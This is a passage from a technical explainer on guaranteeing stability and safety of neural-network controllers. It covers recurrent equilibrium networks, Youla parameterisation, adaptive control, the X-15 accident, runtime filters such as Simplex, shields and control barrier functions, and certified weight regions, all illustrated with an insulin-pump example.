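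The one-neuron pump with $w = 0.02$, $b = -2$ and its output clipped to between 0 and 5 meets all three requirements. In a crude model of the body, 1 unit an hour keeps glucose steady, and each unit above that rate lowers glucose by 125 mg/dL within the hour, while each unit below raises it by the same amount. A response this strong is most likely in a small child. If the sensor first reads 170, the next five hourly readings are 120, 195, 82.5, 207.5 and 63.75. The pump overcorrects every time, and the last reading is dangerously low. In an adult whose glucose moves by only 25 mg/dL per unit, the same pump halves the gap between glucose and 150 mg/dL every hour.

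The loop of pump and body is stable for the adult and unstable for the child. In a stable system, the effects of a disturbance stay bounded or die away. Stability depends on the plant as well as the network, so a stability certificate for a loop always includes assumptions about the plant.

### A network that training cannot make unstable

It is easier to start with the network alone. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, use a strong form of stability called contraction. Start the same system from two different states, $a$ and $b$, and give both runs the same inputs. The system is contracting if the gap between the runs shrinks at least exponentially:

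$$|x_t^a - x_t^b| \le K\alpha^t\,|a - b|, \qquad K > 0,\ 0 \le \alpha < 1.$$

A contracting system gradually forgets where it started. The simplest learned example has one state $x$, one input $u$ and one weight:

$$x_{t+1} = \tanh(\theta)\,x_t + u_t.$$

Subtracting one run from the other removes $u_t$, so each step multiplies the gap by $\tanh(\theta)$. That number lies strictly between −1 and 1 for every real $\theta$, so the system stays stable whatever dataset it is trained on. Without the $\tanh$, a single update could move the multiplier from 0.95 to 1.05, and a gap of 1 would grow to about 131 in a hundred steps.

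Rounding also matters here, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds $\tanh(\theta)$ to exactly 1 at $\theta = 10$, so the gap never shrinks. Using $0.99\tanh(\theta)$ solves this but excludes systems with a very long memory.

### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Revay and colleagues extended this idea to networks with many states and neurons. A recurrent equilibrium network, or REN, computes

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bz_t + Cu_t + b, \qquad z_t = \sigma(Dz_t + Ex_t + Fu_t + c),$$

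where $z_t$ lists the neurons' outputs, the capital letters stand for matrices of weights, $b$ and $c$ are lists of biases, and $\sigma$ is an activation function such as ReLU. The outputs $z_t$ appear on both sides of the second equation, so the computer has to solve for them at every step. A simpler version numbers the neurons and lets each one use only the outputs of earlier ones, which makes the solution a direct calculation.

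A REN is contracting if some measure of distance between states shrinks at every step. This is true if a certain matrix assembled from the weights is positive definite, meaning that $v^\top H v > 0$ for every non-zero vector $v$. Earlier methods enforced such conditions during training, which limited them to fairly small networks. Revay and colleagues instead begin with a matrix that is sure to be positive definite and calculate the weights from it. For any real matrix $X$ and any small positive $\varepsilon$,

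$$H = X^\top X + \varepsilon I \quad\text{satisfies}\quad v^\top H v = \|Xv\|^2 + \varepsilon\|v\|^2 > 0.$$

The smallest case has one state, no neurons and the equation $x_{t+1} = a\,x_t$. $H$ then has two rows and two columns, and the construction sets

$$a = \frac{2h_{12}}{h_{11} + h_{22}}.$$

Because $H$ is positive definite, $|h_{12}| < \sqrt{h_{11}h_{22}}$. A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average, so $\sqrt{h_{11}h_{22}} \le (h_{11} + h_{22})/2$. Together these give $|a| < 1$, so the system is stable whatever four numbers $X$ contains. For example, if the rows of $X$ are $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$, then, ignoring the tiny $\varepsilon$, $h_{11} = 5$, $h_{12} = 5$ and $h_{22} = 10$, which gives $a = \tfrac23$.

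In the full network, $H$ has an extra block of rows and columns for the neurons. The proof uses only the fact that the activation function's slope always lies between 0 and 1, and nothing else about that function. Gradient descent adjusts $X$ freely, along with other matrices that have no effect on stability. Revay and colleagues used this method to train RENs with about 118,000 parameters on the measured vibrations of an F-16 fighter jet.

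Even with this restriction, RENs include every stable linear system and ordinary feedforward networks. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that RENs can approximate any system that is contracting and has a finite Lipschitz constant, so they pass the usefulness test among systems of that kind. The paper also mentions that solving for the neurons' outputs can be slow in large networks, and that the construction doesn't easily accommodate sparse structures such as convolutions.

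### Extending the guarantee to the loop

A stable network can still form an unstable loop with the plant it controls. The one-neuron pump has no memory, so it is contracting on its own, yet it made the child's glucose swing. The Youla parameterisation, a method from the 1970s, avoids this by changing what the network receives as input. The method requires a model of the plant and a base controller that already stabilises it.

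Suppose the plant is $x_{t+1} = 1.5x_t + u_t + d_t$, where $x_t$ is the distance from the target, $u_t$ is the control and $d_t$ is an unpredictable disturbance. Left alone, $x$ grows by half at every step. The base controller $u_t = -x_t$ reduces the factor from 1.5 to 0.5. The network then adds a correction $q_t$, which it computes only from the errors in the model's predictions:

$$x_t - (1.5x_{t-1} + u_{t-1}) = d_{t-1}.$$

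The loop becomes

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + q_t + d_t.$$

The correction changes $x$ but not the prediction errors, because $u_{t-1}$ already includes the correction. The network's output therefore never feeds back into its input. This creates no new loop that could become unstable, so any stable network can supply $q_t$, whatever its weights.

In *Youla-REN*, Wang and Manchester (2021) combined this structure with RENs, so every setting of the free parameters gives a stable loop. In *Neural System Level Synthesis*, Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate (2022) reached a similar design from system level synthesis, which describes a controller by how the whole loop responds to disturbances. They proved that the loop remains stable when any stable network is added to the base controller. If the base controller is also stable on its own, the design can reproduce every stabilising controller for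 that plant, though they caution that RENs may cover only some of these controllers.

The guarantee weakens when the model is wrong. If the true factor in the example is 1.6 instead of 1.5, the prediction error becomes $0.1x_{t-1} + d_{t-1}$, and the network reacts to the results of its own actions. A network that multiplies this error by 5 gives, without disturbances,

$$x_{t+1} = 0.6x_t + 0.5x_{t-1},$$

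which grows by about 7% a step. Keeping the network's Lipschitz constant below 4 prevents this. The path from the network's output back to its input magnifies signals by at most $0.1/(1 - 0.6) = 0.25$, so a signal that goes once around the loop comes back smaller. RENs allow a designer to fix such a bound in advance, but the designer has to know how wrong the model could be.

Barbara and colleagues studied nonlinear plants subject to unknown disturbances, where the controller has to estimate the plant's state. They constructed an example in which two runs with the same constant disturbance never converge to each other, even though the model is perfect and the base loop, the estimator and the network are all contracting. They also proved that the lasting gap between the runs can't exceed a multiple of the largest disturbance. For the pump, that bound might still allow dangerous glucose swings.

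### What happens in training

Furieri and colleagues tested their guarantee on two simulated vehicles that had to pass through a narrow valley. They trained the network on 500 random starting positions over 5 seconds, or 100 time steps, and then ran the vehicles for 500 steps from ten random starts. The vehicles reached their targets and stopped even with the untrained network. They avoided collisions only after training, because the stability proof does not cover what happens on the way to the target.

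Barbara and colleagues compared a Youla network with a more common design, in which the learned correction uses the raw measurements. They first tested both on a textbook problem whose best controller is very close to unstable. Training covered 100 seconds of operation at a time. One of the ordinary networks was visibly unstable after 687 rounds of training. Others looked stable after 1,500 and 4,000 rounds but became unstable in tests longer than 100 seconds. The Youla networks stayed stable throughout and came close to the best possible performance.

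In a harder test, a simulated 1 kg cart balanced a 10-metre pole that weighed anywhere from 0.14 to 0.35 kg. The base controller was designed for a 0.2 kg pole. To allow for the difference in mass, Barbara and colleagues limited the network's Lipschitz constant to 1.7 after filtering its input. The network stayed stable across the whole range and performed nearly as well as a fixed linear controller given the true mass. An ordinary recurrent network did well with most poles but lost control of the lightest ones, and this failure was hard to see within the training period.

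A manufacturer that simulated the ordinary network only for as long as it had trained would therefore have approved some unstable controllers.

### Designs that still need a test after training

*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (Calafiore and El Ghaoui, 2026) places fewer restrictions on the controller. Its networks also solve an equation for the neurons' outputs, but have no memory. After every training update, a projection keeps the sum of the weights' absolute values in each row of one matrix below 1. This guarantees that the equation has exactly one solution, but not that the loop is stable.

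One approach is to test the controller for stability after training, with its weights fixed. A program searches for a distance measure that shrinks at every step of the loop, and the controller passes only if the program finds one. A controller that fails is trained again, for example with a penalty for failing the test. Searching for the weights and the distance measure together would be much harder. The certificate covers only the controller that was tested, so every later update requires another test.

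Their work also shows a limit on all stability guarantees. They consider the plant $x_{t+1} = 1.5x_t + u_t$ with a control that can't exceed 1 in either direction. From $x = 2.2$, even the strongest correction leads to $1.5 \times 2.2 - 1 = 2.3$, and no controller can recover from any point beyond 2. Clipping the output makes each action safe, but it can invalidate a stability proof that assumed unlimited control. For an unstable plant with a limited actuator, designers can certify stability only within a region of starting points.

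Within such a region, a learned controller can outperform linear ones. Calafiore and El Ghaoui proved that, for starting points between −1 and 1, a network with two ReLUs has an average total cost of 0.361. Every linear controller that respects the limit, even one with memory, has a cost of at least 0.417.

### Learning while the controller is running

A proof that a controller is stable for every fixed set of weights doesn't automatically cover one whose weights change during use. Suppose one version of a system turns the state $(a, b)$ into $(2b, 0)$, and the next version turns it into $(0, 2a)$. Either version alone reaches $(0, 0)$ in two steps. If the system alternates between them at every step, the state goes from $(1, 1)$ to $(2, 0)$, $(0, 4)$, $(8, 0)$ and $(0, 16)$. A pump that learns from every reading has much less time to settle between updates than one that updates once a month.

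Adaptive control, a field much older than deep learning, solves this by proving stability for the controller and its learning rule together. The simplest case is a plant

$$x' = \theta\,\phi(x) + u,$$

where $x'$ is the rate of change of $x$, $\phi$ is a known function and $\theta$ is an unknown constant. The controller keeps an estimate $\hat\theta$ and uses it to cancel the unknown term:

$$u = -kx - \hat\theta\,\phi(x), \qquad \hat\theta' = \gamma\,x\,\phi(x).$$

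Here $k$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants that set the strength of the correction and the speed of learning. The proof follows a quantity that behaves like energy, called a Lyapunov function:

$$V = \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{(\theta - \hat\theta)^2}{2\gamma}.$$

1. Substituting the control into the plant gives $x' = -kx + (\theta - \hat\theta)\phi(x)$.
2. The first part of $V$ therefore changes at the rate $x\,x' = -kx^2 + (\theta - \hat\theta)\,x\,\phi(x)$.
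3. The second part changes at the rate $-(\theta - \hat\theta)\,\hat\theta'/\gamma = -(\theta - \hat\theta)\,x\,\phi(x)$.
4. The last two terms cancel, which leaves $V' = -kx^2$.

So $V$ never rises, and both $x$ and the error in $\hat\theta$ stay bounded. If $\phi$ is continuous, $x$ also approaches 0. The designer doesn't need to know $\theta$ or the starting values. The learning rule can produce bad estimates, but it never keeps one long enough for $x$ to grow without limit. The guarantee therefore covers one training algorithm and all the data it could receive from a plant of the assumed form.

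The estimate need not become correct, because learning stops once the error is gone. Let $\phi(x) = x$, $\theta = 2$ and $k = \gamma = 1$, and start from $x = 1$ and $\hat\theta = 0$. At first the correction is too weak, and $x$ rises to 1.41. As the estimate keeps growing, $x$ falls to 0, and $\hat\theta$ stops at 2.41, above the true value of 2.

The same proof works if $\hat\theta$ is a list of weights and $\phi(x)$ a list of fixed functions, which covers a neural network in which only the last layer learns. If the earlier layers learn too, the output is no longer linear in the weights, so the terms cancel only approximately. The designer must then bound the remainder or add a control term strong enough to overcome it. In 2022, control theorists published the first weight-update rules with a proof for every layer of a deep feedforward network, and they have since extended them to residual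 and recurrent networks. If a network can only approximate the unknown part of the plant, the proofs usually show that the error shrinks to a small band around zero. All these proofs assume that designers know the form of the plant's equations, and they cover only a narrow kind of safety, which is how closely a physical system follows its target.

### The X-15 accident

Aircraft designers used learning controllers before such proofs were available. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. One of the three X-15s carried the MH-96, a controller that adjusted its own gains, the factors by which it multiplied errors to produce corrections. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) explains that the MH-96 raised the gains until it detected oscillations at around half a cycle a second, and then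 lowered them. Pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the two with fixed gains.

On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance slightly degraded control of the X-15 as it climbed. The aircraft's heading then drifted and was off by 15 degrees at its peak altitude of 266,000 feet. It went into a spin at five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet but was in an upside-down dive. The MH-96, the aircraft's adaptive control system, began to oscillate, which prevented further recovery. The aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet, and Adams died. A later NASA review, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, calls this the first and only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

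The MH-96 had no stability proof, so the accident isn't evidence against controllers that have one. It does show that a good flight record can be a poor substitute for a proof, since the gain rule had worked on many flights, but none of them had involved this combination of faults.

### When the assumptions of a proof are false

By 1980, several adaptive controllers had stability proofs. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that these proofs were not enough to guarantee stability in practice. The proofs assumed that designers knew certain facts about the plant's structure, including a limit on its complexity. Real plants always have some fast behaviour that the model omits, such as slight bending of the structure or a lag in a motor, and are always subject to outside disturbances.

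The simple controller above can show the problem. Let $\phi(x) = x$, and suppose the sensor adds an error $d$ to its reading. The learning rule becomes

$$\hat\theta' = \gamma\,(x + d)^2.$$

The right-hand side is never negative, so the estimate can only rise. If a sensor error persists, the estimate keeps rising and the controller's corrections get stronger without limit. This does no harm in the idealised plant, but a real motor or sensor responds with a small delay, so a strong enough correction arrives late and enlarges the error it should remove.

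Rohrs and colleagues simulated a controller designed for a plant with one state, but the simulated plant also had a fast, well-damped oscillation. The controller had to hold the output at 2 while a disturbance of size 0.5 acted on the measurement. The output appeared to settle, but one of the controller's parameters kept drifting until the loop suddenly became unstable. The same drift occurred at every disturbance frequency they tried. Halving the disturbance would make the failure take about four times as long but wouldn't prevent it. They concluded that none of these algorithms was suitable for practical use.

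The earlier proofs were mathematically correct, but they relied on false assumptions about the environment, in the terms of Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's verification theorem. The finding caused years of debate, so the journal that published the final version (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) added a commentary.

Researchers responded with several changes to the learning rule. A dead zone stops learning when the error is small enough to be noise. Leakage constantly pulls the estimate back towards a preset value. Projection stops the estimate at the edge of a range that the designers have chosen. Suppose the designers know that $\theta$ lies between 0 and 3, and the rule would push $\hat\theta$ above 3. Holding it at 3 leaves an extra term $(\theta - 3)\,x\,\phi(x)$ in $V'$. Since $\theta$ is at most 3 and the rule was pushing upwards, this term is never positive, and $V$ still falls at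 least as fast as before. The controller's gain now has a known maximum, so engineers can check once whether the real plant tolerates it.

A bounded estimate doesn't by itself show how much unmodelled behaviour a controller can withstand, and this question stayed open for decades. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues eventually used projection to prove robustness for linear plants whose full state the controller can measure, though aircraft and human bodies don't fit that description exactly.

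Dydek and colleagues put a modern controller with bounded parameters into a simulated X-15 and modelled the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The MH-96 lost control, while the new controller completed the flight. Their claim that modern controllers would have made all 200 flights safe is too strong. They had no flight recording of the accident, so the 80% loss was a guess, and their simulation didn't reproduce the pilot's recovery from the spin. The new controller's design also allowed for exactly this type of failure.

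### Neural networks that learned in flight

NASA later flew a learning neural network on a modified F-15 fighter. According to *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, the network first learned in real time in 2006, while the flight computer simulated damage to the aircraft. In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes describe a test in which the computer simulated a stabilator (a movable tail surface) frozen in place.

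The learning mostly went as planned. Bosworth reported that the weights moved in the right direction and that turbulence and sensor noise did no harm. The safety system switched the network off only after very aggressive inputs from the pilot. However, Burken, Hanson and colleagues write in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that these early flights showed potential gains when the simulated damage made the aircraft less stable, but little or no gain when a control surface failed.

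The network also made the aircraft prone to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforce each other. Bosworth attributes this to an interaction between the pilot and the network, which were both adapting. A proof that treats the pilot's commands as an outside input leaves out the feedback loop through the pilot. A pump has a similar loop through its wearer, who will eat something sweet when they feel their glucose falling, and may start doing so earlier or later as the pump's behaviour changes. The pump's designers would have to include that habit in their model of the plant, or show that the loop stays stable for any habit a wearer is likely to form.

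## Filters that check an unrestricted network while it runs

A runtime filter checks each action the network proposes and replaces unsafe ones. Unlike stability proofs, it doesn't restrict how engineers build the network or how the network learns.

Insulin keeps working for hours after a pump delivers it. Suppose each unit still at work will lower the wearer's glucose by at most 50 mg/dL, and nothing else will lower it. Let $g$ be the current reading and $a$ the number of units still at work. The situation is recoverable if

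$$g - 50a \ge 70.$$

The filter allows a dose of $u$ units only if $g - 50(a + u) \ge 70$, where $g$ is the glucose reading and $a$ is the number of units still at work. Otherwise the pump delivers nothing. At a reading of 170 with 1.5 units still at work, the filter allows at most 0.5 more. There is a short proof that glucose never falls below 70.

1. The pump starts in a recoverable situation.
2. If the filter allows a dose, the situation after the dose is recoverable, because that is what the filter checked.
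3. As insulin gets used up, $50a$ falls by 50 per unit and $g$ falls by at most 50 per unit, so $g - 50a$ never falls.
4. The situation therefore stays recoverable. Since $a$ can't be negative, $g$ stays at or above 70.

The network appears nowhere in this proof, so the guarantee holds for any network and any training data, and also while the network is still learning. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, draw the practical conclusion that engineers needn't repeat the verification when they change the controller. The proof depends instead on the model of the body, the sensor and the filter's own code. (An output layer inside the network could apply the same rule, but it would need the same model and the value of $a$.)

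### Switching while recovery is still possible

A filter that acted only when the glucose reading reached 70 would act too late. At a reading of 75 with 1 unit of insulin still active, glucose may fall to 25 even if the pump stops immediately.

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a car approaching a wall. If the car can brake at 1 metre per second squared, it needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop from a speed of $v$, so at distance $d$ it can still stop only if

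$$v^2 \le 2d.$$

At 8 metres from an obstacle, the car's maximum safe speed is 4 metres per second. A car travelling at 6 metres per second at that distance hasn't hit the obstacle yet, but no controller can prevent the collision. The filter therefore has to keep the car inside the recoverable set, which contains the states from which a controller can still avoid a collision. This set is smaller than the set of states in which no collision has happened yet.

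For the car and the pump, the recoverable set can be written as a one-line formula. For more complicated systems, engineers can search in advance for a function that marks out a region the system never leaves under the backup controller. This search quickly gets harder as the number of state variables grows. The alternative is for the filter to simulate the backup controller while the system runs. It predicts the state that a proposed action would lead to, simulates the backup from there, and allows the action only if the simulated path stays safe and ends in a state known to be safe indefinitely, such as a parked car or an aircraft flying in a circle.

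A filter that simulates a single path treats the model as exact. To allow for disturbances, the filter can instead compute a reachable set, which contains every state the system might reach. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), a vehicle switches to its safety controller if its reachable set touches an obstacle or another vehicle's reachable set.

### The Simplex architecture

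The oldest of the three main designs is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has an untrusted controller that performs well, a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified, and a switching rule that determines which one is in control. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, still relies on it for safety during operation.

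The switching rule must also specify when the untrusted controller regains control. If it does so as soon as the danger passes, control may flip back and forth many times a second, which wears out motors and is unpleasant for passengers. Many systems therefore keep the backup in control until a further condition is met, such as a fixed delay or a human's approval.

Verifying the backup in advance can be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that the backup doesn't need advance verification if the filter checks the backup's plans during operation. The backup can then be another neural network. If its newest plan fails the check, the system follows the last plan that passed. In the paper's simulations, this prevented collisions in groups of F-16s, even though the controllers sometimes gave unsafe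 commands.

### Shields built from a logical specification

Some safety rules concern the order of events, such as "after a large dose, do not give another until two new readings have arrived". Linear temporal logic can express such rules because it adds terms like "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. A program can turn such a rule into a filter, called a shield. To do this, it needs a finite model of the environment that lists what the controller can do and how the environment may respond.

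Suppose the model sorts glucose into levels from 0 to 5, where level 0 is dangerously low. A large dose lowers glucose by one or two levels after an hour, and nothing else lowers it. The program starts from level 0 and works backwards.

- It deletes level 0.
- It deletes level 2 with a dose at work, because this may become level 0 whatever the pump does next.
- It forbids a large dose at level 2, because that leads to a deleted state.
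- It forbids a second large dose at level 3 while the first is still working, because an hour later glucose may be at level 1 or 2 with a dose at work.

The program continues until a full pass changes nothing. The shield then blocks every forbidden action, whichever network proposes it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) reports that shielded networks performed at least as well as unshielded ones in all its tests, and that most learned better. The main drawback, according to the paper, is that shielding needs a model of which actions are unsafe. For continuous quantities such as speed or glucose, a finite model is often too coarse to be useful or too large to analyze.

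### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids both the finite model and the abrupt switch. It is a function $h(x)$ of the system's state $x$ that is positive when the state is safe and zero at the edge of the safe set. The filter allows an action only if $h$ falls no faster than $\alpha h(x)$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant:

$$h'(x) \ge -\alpha\,h(x).$$

The value of $h$ may fall quickly far from the edge but must not fall at the edge itself. If the condition always holds, $h$ at time $t$ is at least $h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, which never becomes negative.

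Take a vehicle at distance $d$ from a wall, with a controller that sets its speed $v$ directly. If $h = d$, then $h' = -v$, and the condition becomes

$$v \le \alpha d.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, the vehicle may travel at up to 10 metres per second when it is 20 metres from the wall, and up to 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres away. If the network proposes 15 metres per second at 20 metres, the filter reduces it to 10, the nearest allowed speed. Whatever speed the network proposes, the vehicle slows smoothly and never reaches the wall. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently.

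Real vehicles can't change speed instantly. Following the limit requires braking at up to $\alpha^2 d$, which is 5 metres per second squared at 20 metres but an impossible 25 at 100 metres. The controller of a real car sets the acceleration $u$, which doesn't appear in $h' = -v$, so the condition gives the filter nothing to adjust. Hobbs and colleagues instead build $h$ from the recoverable set. For the car that can brake at 1 metre per second squared, $h = 2d - v^2$, and the condition becomes

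$$2v(1 + u) \le \alpha\,(2d - v^2).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a car travelling at 4 metres per second, 10 metres from the wall, must brake at half strength or more ($u \le -0.5$). Full braking, $u = -1$, always satisfies the condition, so the filter always has at least one allowed action.

The Robotarium, a laboratory whose robots anyone can program over the internet, uses a filter of this type. Its operators can't check every program that strangers send them, so the filter adjusts the robots' commands just enough to prevent collisions.

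### One model for performance and another for safety

The same separation works inside a controller that plans ahead. Model predictive control uses a model to find the best sequence of actions over the next few steps, carries out the first action, and plans again from the new state. Aswani and colleagues' learning-based version, from the early 2010s, uses a learned model, which can be a neural network, to predict how well each plan will perform, and a fixed model with known error bounds to determine which plans are allowed.

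Suppose the pump's fixed model predicts that each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 30 mg/dL, give or take 15. At a reading of 200 with no insulin already active, the worst case is a fall of 45 per unit, so the plan may include at most $130/45 \approx 2.9$ units to keep glucose from falling below 70. Within that limit, the controller picks the best dose according to the learned model. If bad data lead the learned model to predict that insulin hardly works, the controller will always choose 2.9 units at this reading. That may be too much for good control, but glucose still won't fall below 70. Errors add up over several steps, so the limits get tighter for actions further ahead.

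The guarantee holds for any learned model as long as the true response stays within the fixed model's error bounds. Better data can improve the plans but doesn't relax the limits unless someone also proves narrower bounds.

### An experiment with fifteen simulated systems

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) measured what a filter prevents and what its drawbacks are in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*. For each of 15 simulated systems, they trained a network and then searched for a much simpler program that imitated it. For a pendulum balanced upright, one program multiplies the angle by −12.05 and the angular speed by −5.87, and adds the results. A solver then looked for a region that the system never leaves while the program controls it. If the solver found none, the search started again with a smaller range of starting points. The final backup combined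 enough programs to cover the whole original range.

Each system ran 1,000 times for 5,000 steps, with and without the filter. The table shows five of the systems, and its last two columns give the average number of steps each needed to settle.

| System | Violations without filter | Interventions with filter | Extra running time | Steps, filtered network | Steps, backup alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
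| Glucose and insulin | 0 | 0 | 5.2% | 2,464 | 2,599 |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44 | 59 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 146 | 514 |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 39 | 55 |
| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 694 | 1,135 |

The filter prevented every violation. On the pendulum, it overrode 65 of the network's 5 million decisions. The filtered network settled faster than the backup alone in all 15 systems, which is the reason to use an untrusted network instead of only the backup. Zhu and colleagues don't report how fast the unfiltered networks settled, so the table doesn't show how much the interventions reduced performance.

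The absence of violations is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulations used the same equations as the proofs. When Zhu and colleagues made a pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, they had to compute a new filter, which took about ten minutes. Retraining the network would not have required a new filter, though it can make the filter intervene more often.

### Filters in aircraft

The best-known filter in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, checks a human pilot. In use on F-16s since 2014, it repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled level and pulled up hard. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system performs the manoeuvre. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet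 above the ground.

The standards organisation ASTM has turned the Simplex design into a standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269. Under ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the untrusted part may be any software or hardware that hasn't gone through the usual aviation checks, including machine learning. Four other parts need those checks: one that validates incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. One appendix works through the example of a neural network that adapts during flight. The 2021 edition also lets manufacturers upgrade the untrusted part after certification with little change to the approval, which is close to what the pump's manufacturer wants for its monthly updates.

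NASA's *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) is more cautious. It recommends that developers verify the backup from every state in which it might have to take over, and adds that they must still assure the system the filter monitors. The mathematical guarantee holds however bad the network is, provided the assumptions are true. Engineers are never certain that they are, and if one fails, only the network's own good behaviour protects the user.

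### Objections and replies

A filter can fail if its model or sensors are inaccurate. If a glucose reading is far too high, for example, the filter can still let through a dangerous dose. Designers can allow for errors of a known size. If the vehicle's distance sensor may be off by 2 metres, a speed limit of $\alpha(d - 2)$ is still safe, and it lowers the limit at 20 metres from 10 to 9 metres per second. Designers can also compare sensors to detect larger faults, but there may be no good response to a detected fault. The F-16's system doesn't act when a subsystem it depends on has failed, so the pilot loses its protection.

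A filter can also hide the fact that a network has forgotten how to act safely. *SafeAdapt* raises this objection against shields. The wearer sees a pump that works, while the filter corrects more and more of the network's doses. Something similar happened within single runs of the eight-car platoon, where the network often proposed another unsafe action right after a correction. Designers can at least count the interventions and investigate if they increase. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) retrain the network during operation after it proposes an unsafe action, then return control to it. They tested this on systems including a simulated artificial pancreas.

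Because a filter must allow for the worst case, it sometimes intervenes unnecessarily. The pump's filter is based on a fall of 50 mg/dL per unit, so at a reading of 170 it allows 2 units at work. A wearer whose glucose falls by only 25 per unit could safely have 4. In Zhu and colleagues' oscillator test, about a quarter of the interventions were unnecessary. A more detailed safe region usually reduces interventions but takes longer to evaluate. For the self-driving car, a more detailed region raised the extra running time from 7% to 27% and cut interventions by only 4%. People may also switch off a filter that annoys them. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots turn off the F-16's system, so its designers delay the manoeuvre until after an alert pilot would have acted.

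A filter covers only hazards that its designers can express in terms of what the system measures, and this is the hardest objection to answer. The pump's filter, like an output layer, misses insulin injected by hand. Its backup is to deliver no insulin, which protects against low glucose but becomes dangerous after many hours because glucose climbs too high. The F-16's designers had to add a rule against automatic recovery during aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could endanger two aircraft. They could write that rule because they had thought of the hazard and the aircraft can detect when it is refuelling.

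## Regions of weights within which a trained network may be updated

A runtime filter lets the network learn anything, including unsafe behaviour that the filter must then correct. Another approach keeps unsafe behaviour out of the network without a new architecture. Engineers verify a trained network once, together with a region of weights around it. Any algorithm may then propose an update from any data, and a projection moves the new weights back into the region if they have left it.

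For example, the network $f = wx$ has one weight, which training has set to 1, and its output at $x = 2$ must be at least 1.5. For every $w$ from 0.8 to 1.2, the output lies between 1.6 and 2.4, so the whole interval is safe. If later training would set $w$ to 0.5, the projection returns 0.8. If it would set $w$ to 1.4, the projection returns 1.2, even though 1.4 would also have been safe, because the proof covers only the interval and the projection doesn't check weights outside it.

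For the one-neuron pump, the month's retraining raised $w$ to 0.018. If it were confined to the certified region, it would end at the region's edge, $w = 0.01625$, where the highest rate is exactly 5 units an hour. The manufacturer could release that update without a new check.

### A guarantee for every new dataset

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues define safety as a property of the update procedure. Let $\phi(\theta, x, y)$ be a score for the network's behaviour on one example, where lower is better. In their experiments it amounts to 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The procedure $M$ takes the current weights and a new dataset $D'$ and returns a change to the weights. It is safe if

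$$\forall D':\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\phi(\theta + M(\theta, D'),\, x,\, y)\big] \le \delta.$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of examples from the task the network has already learned, and $\delta$ is the highest acceptable average score. With $\delta = 0.1$, the network must stay at least 90% accurate on the old task. The definition cannot require good results on $D'$, because an adversary may have chosen $D'$.

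A locally invariant domain is a connected set $T$ of weights that contains the current $\theta$ and meets the same limit throughout:

$$\forall \theta' \in T:\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\phi(\theta', x, y)\big] \le \delta.$$

Any update procedure becomes safe if it ends with a projection onto $T$. The experiments use boxes, which give each weight its own lower and upper limit, so projecting means clipping each weight separately. Training clips the weights after every step, so it optimizes them within the box. If the network must later preserve a second task too, its weights must stay in the overlap of the two boxes.

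### Bounding the output for a whole region

A box of weights contains infinitely many networks. Interval bound propagation covers them all in one calculation by passing lower and upper limits through the layers. Here the input is a single example and each weight has a range, although verifiers often use the method with fixed weights and a range of inputs.

1. Each layer multiplies and adds intervals instead of numbers. A weight between 0.8 and 1.2 times an input of 2 gives a value between 1.6 and 2.4.
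2. If the activation function never decreases, as with ReLU, applying it to both limits gives the new limits.
3. At the end, every class has a lowest and a highest possible score. The example counts as correct only if the right class's lowest score beats every other class's highest.

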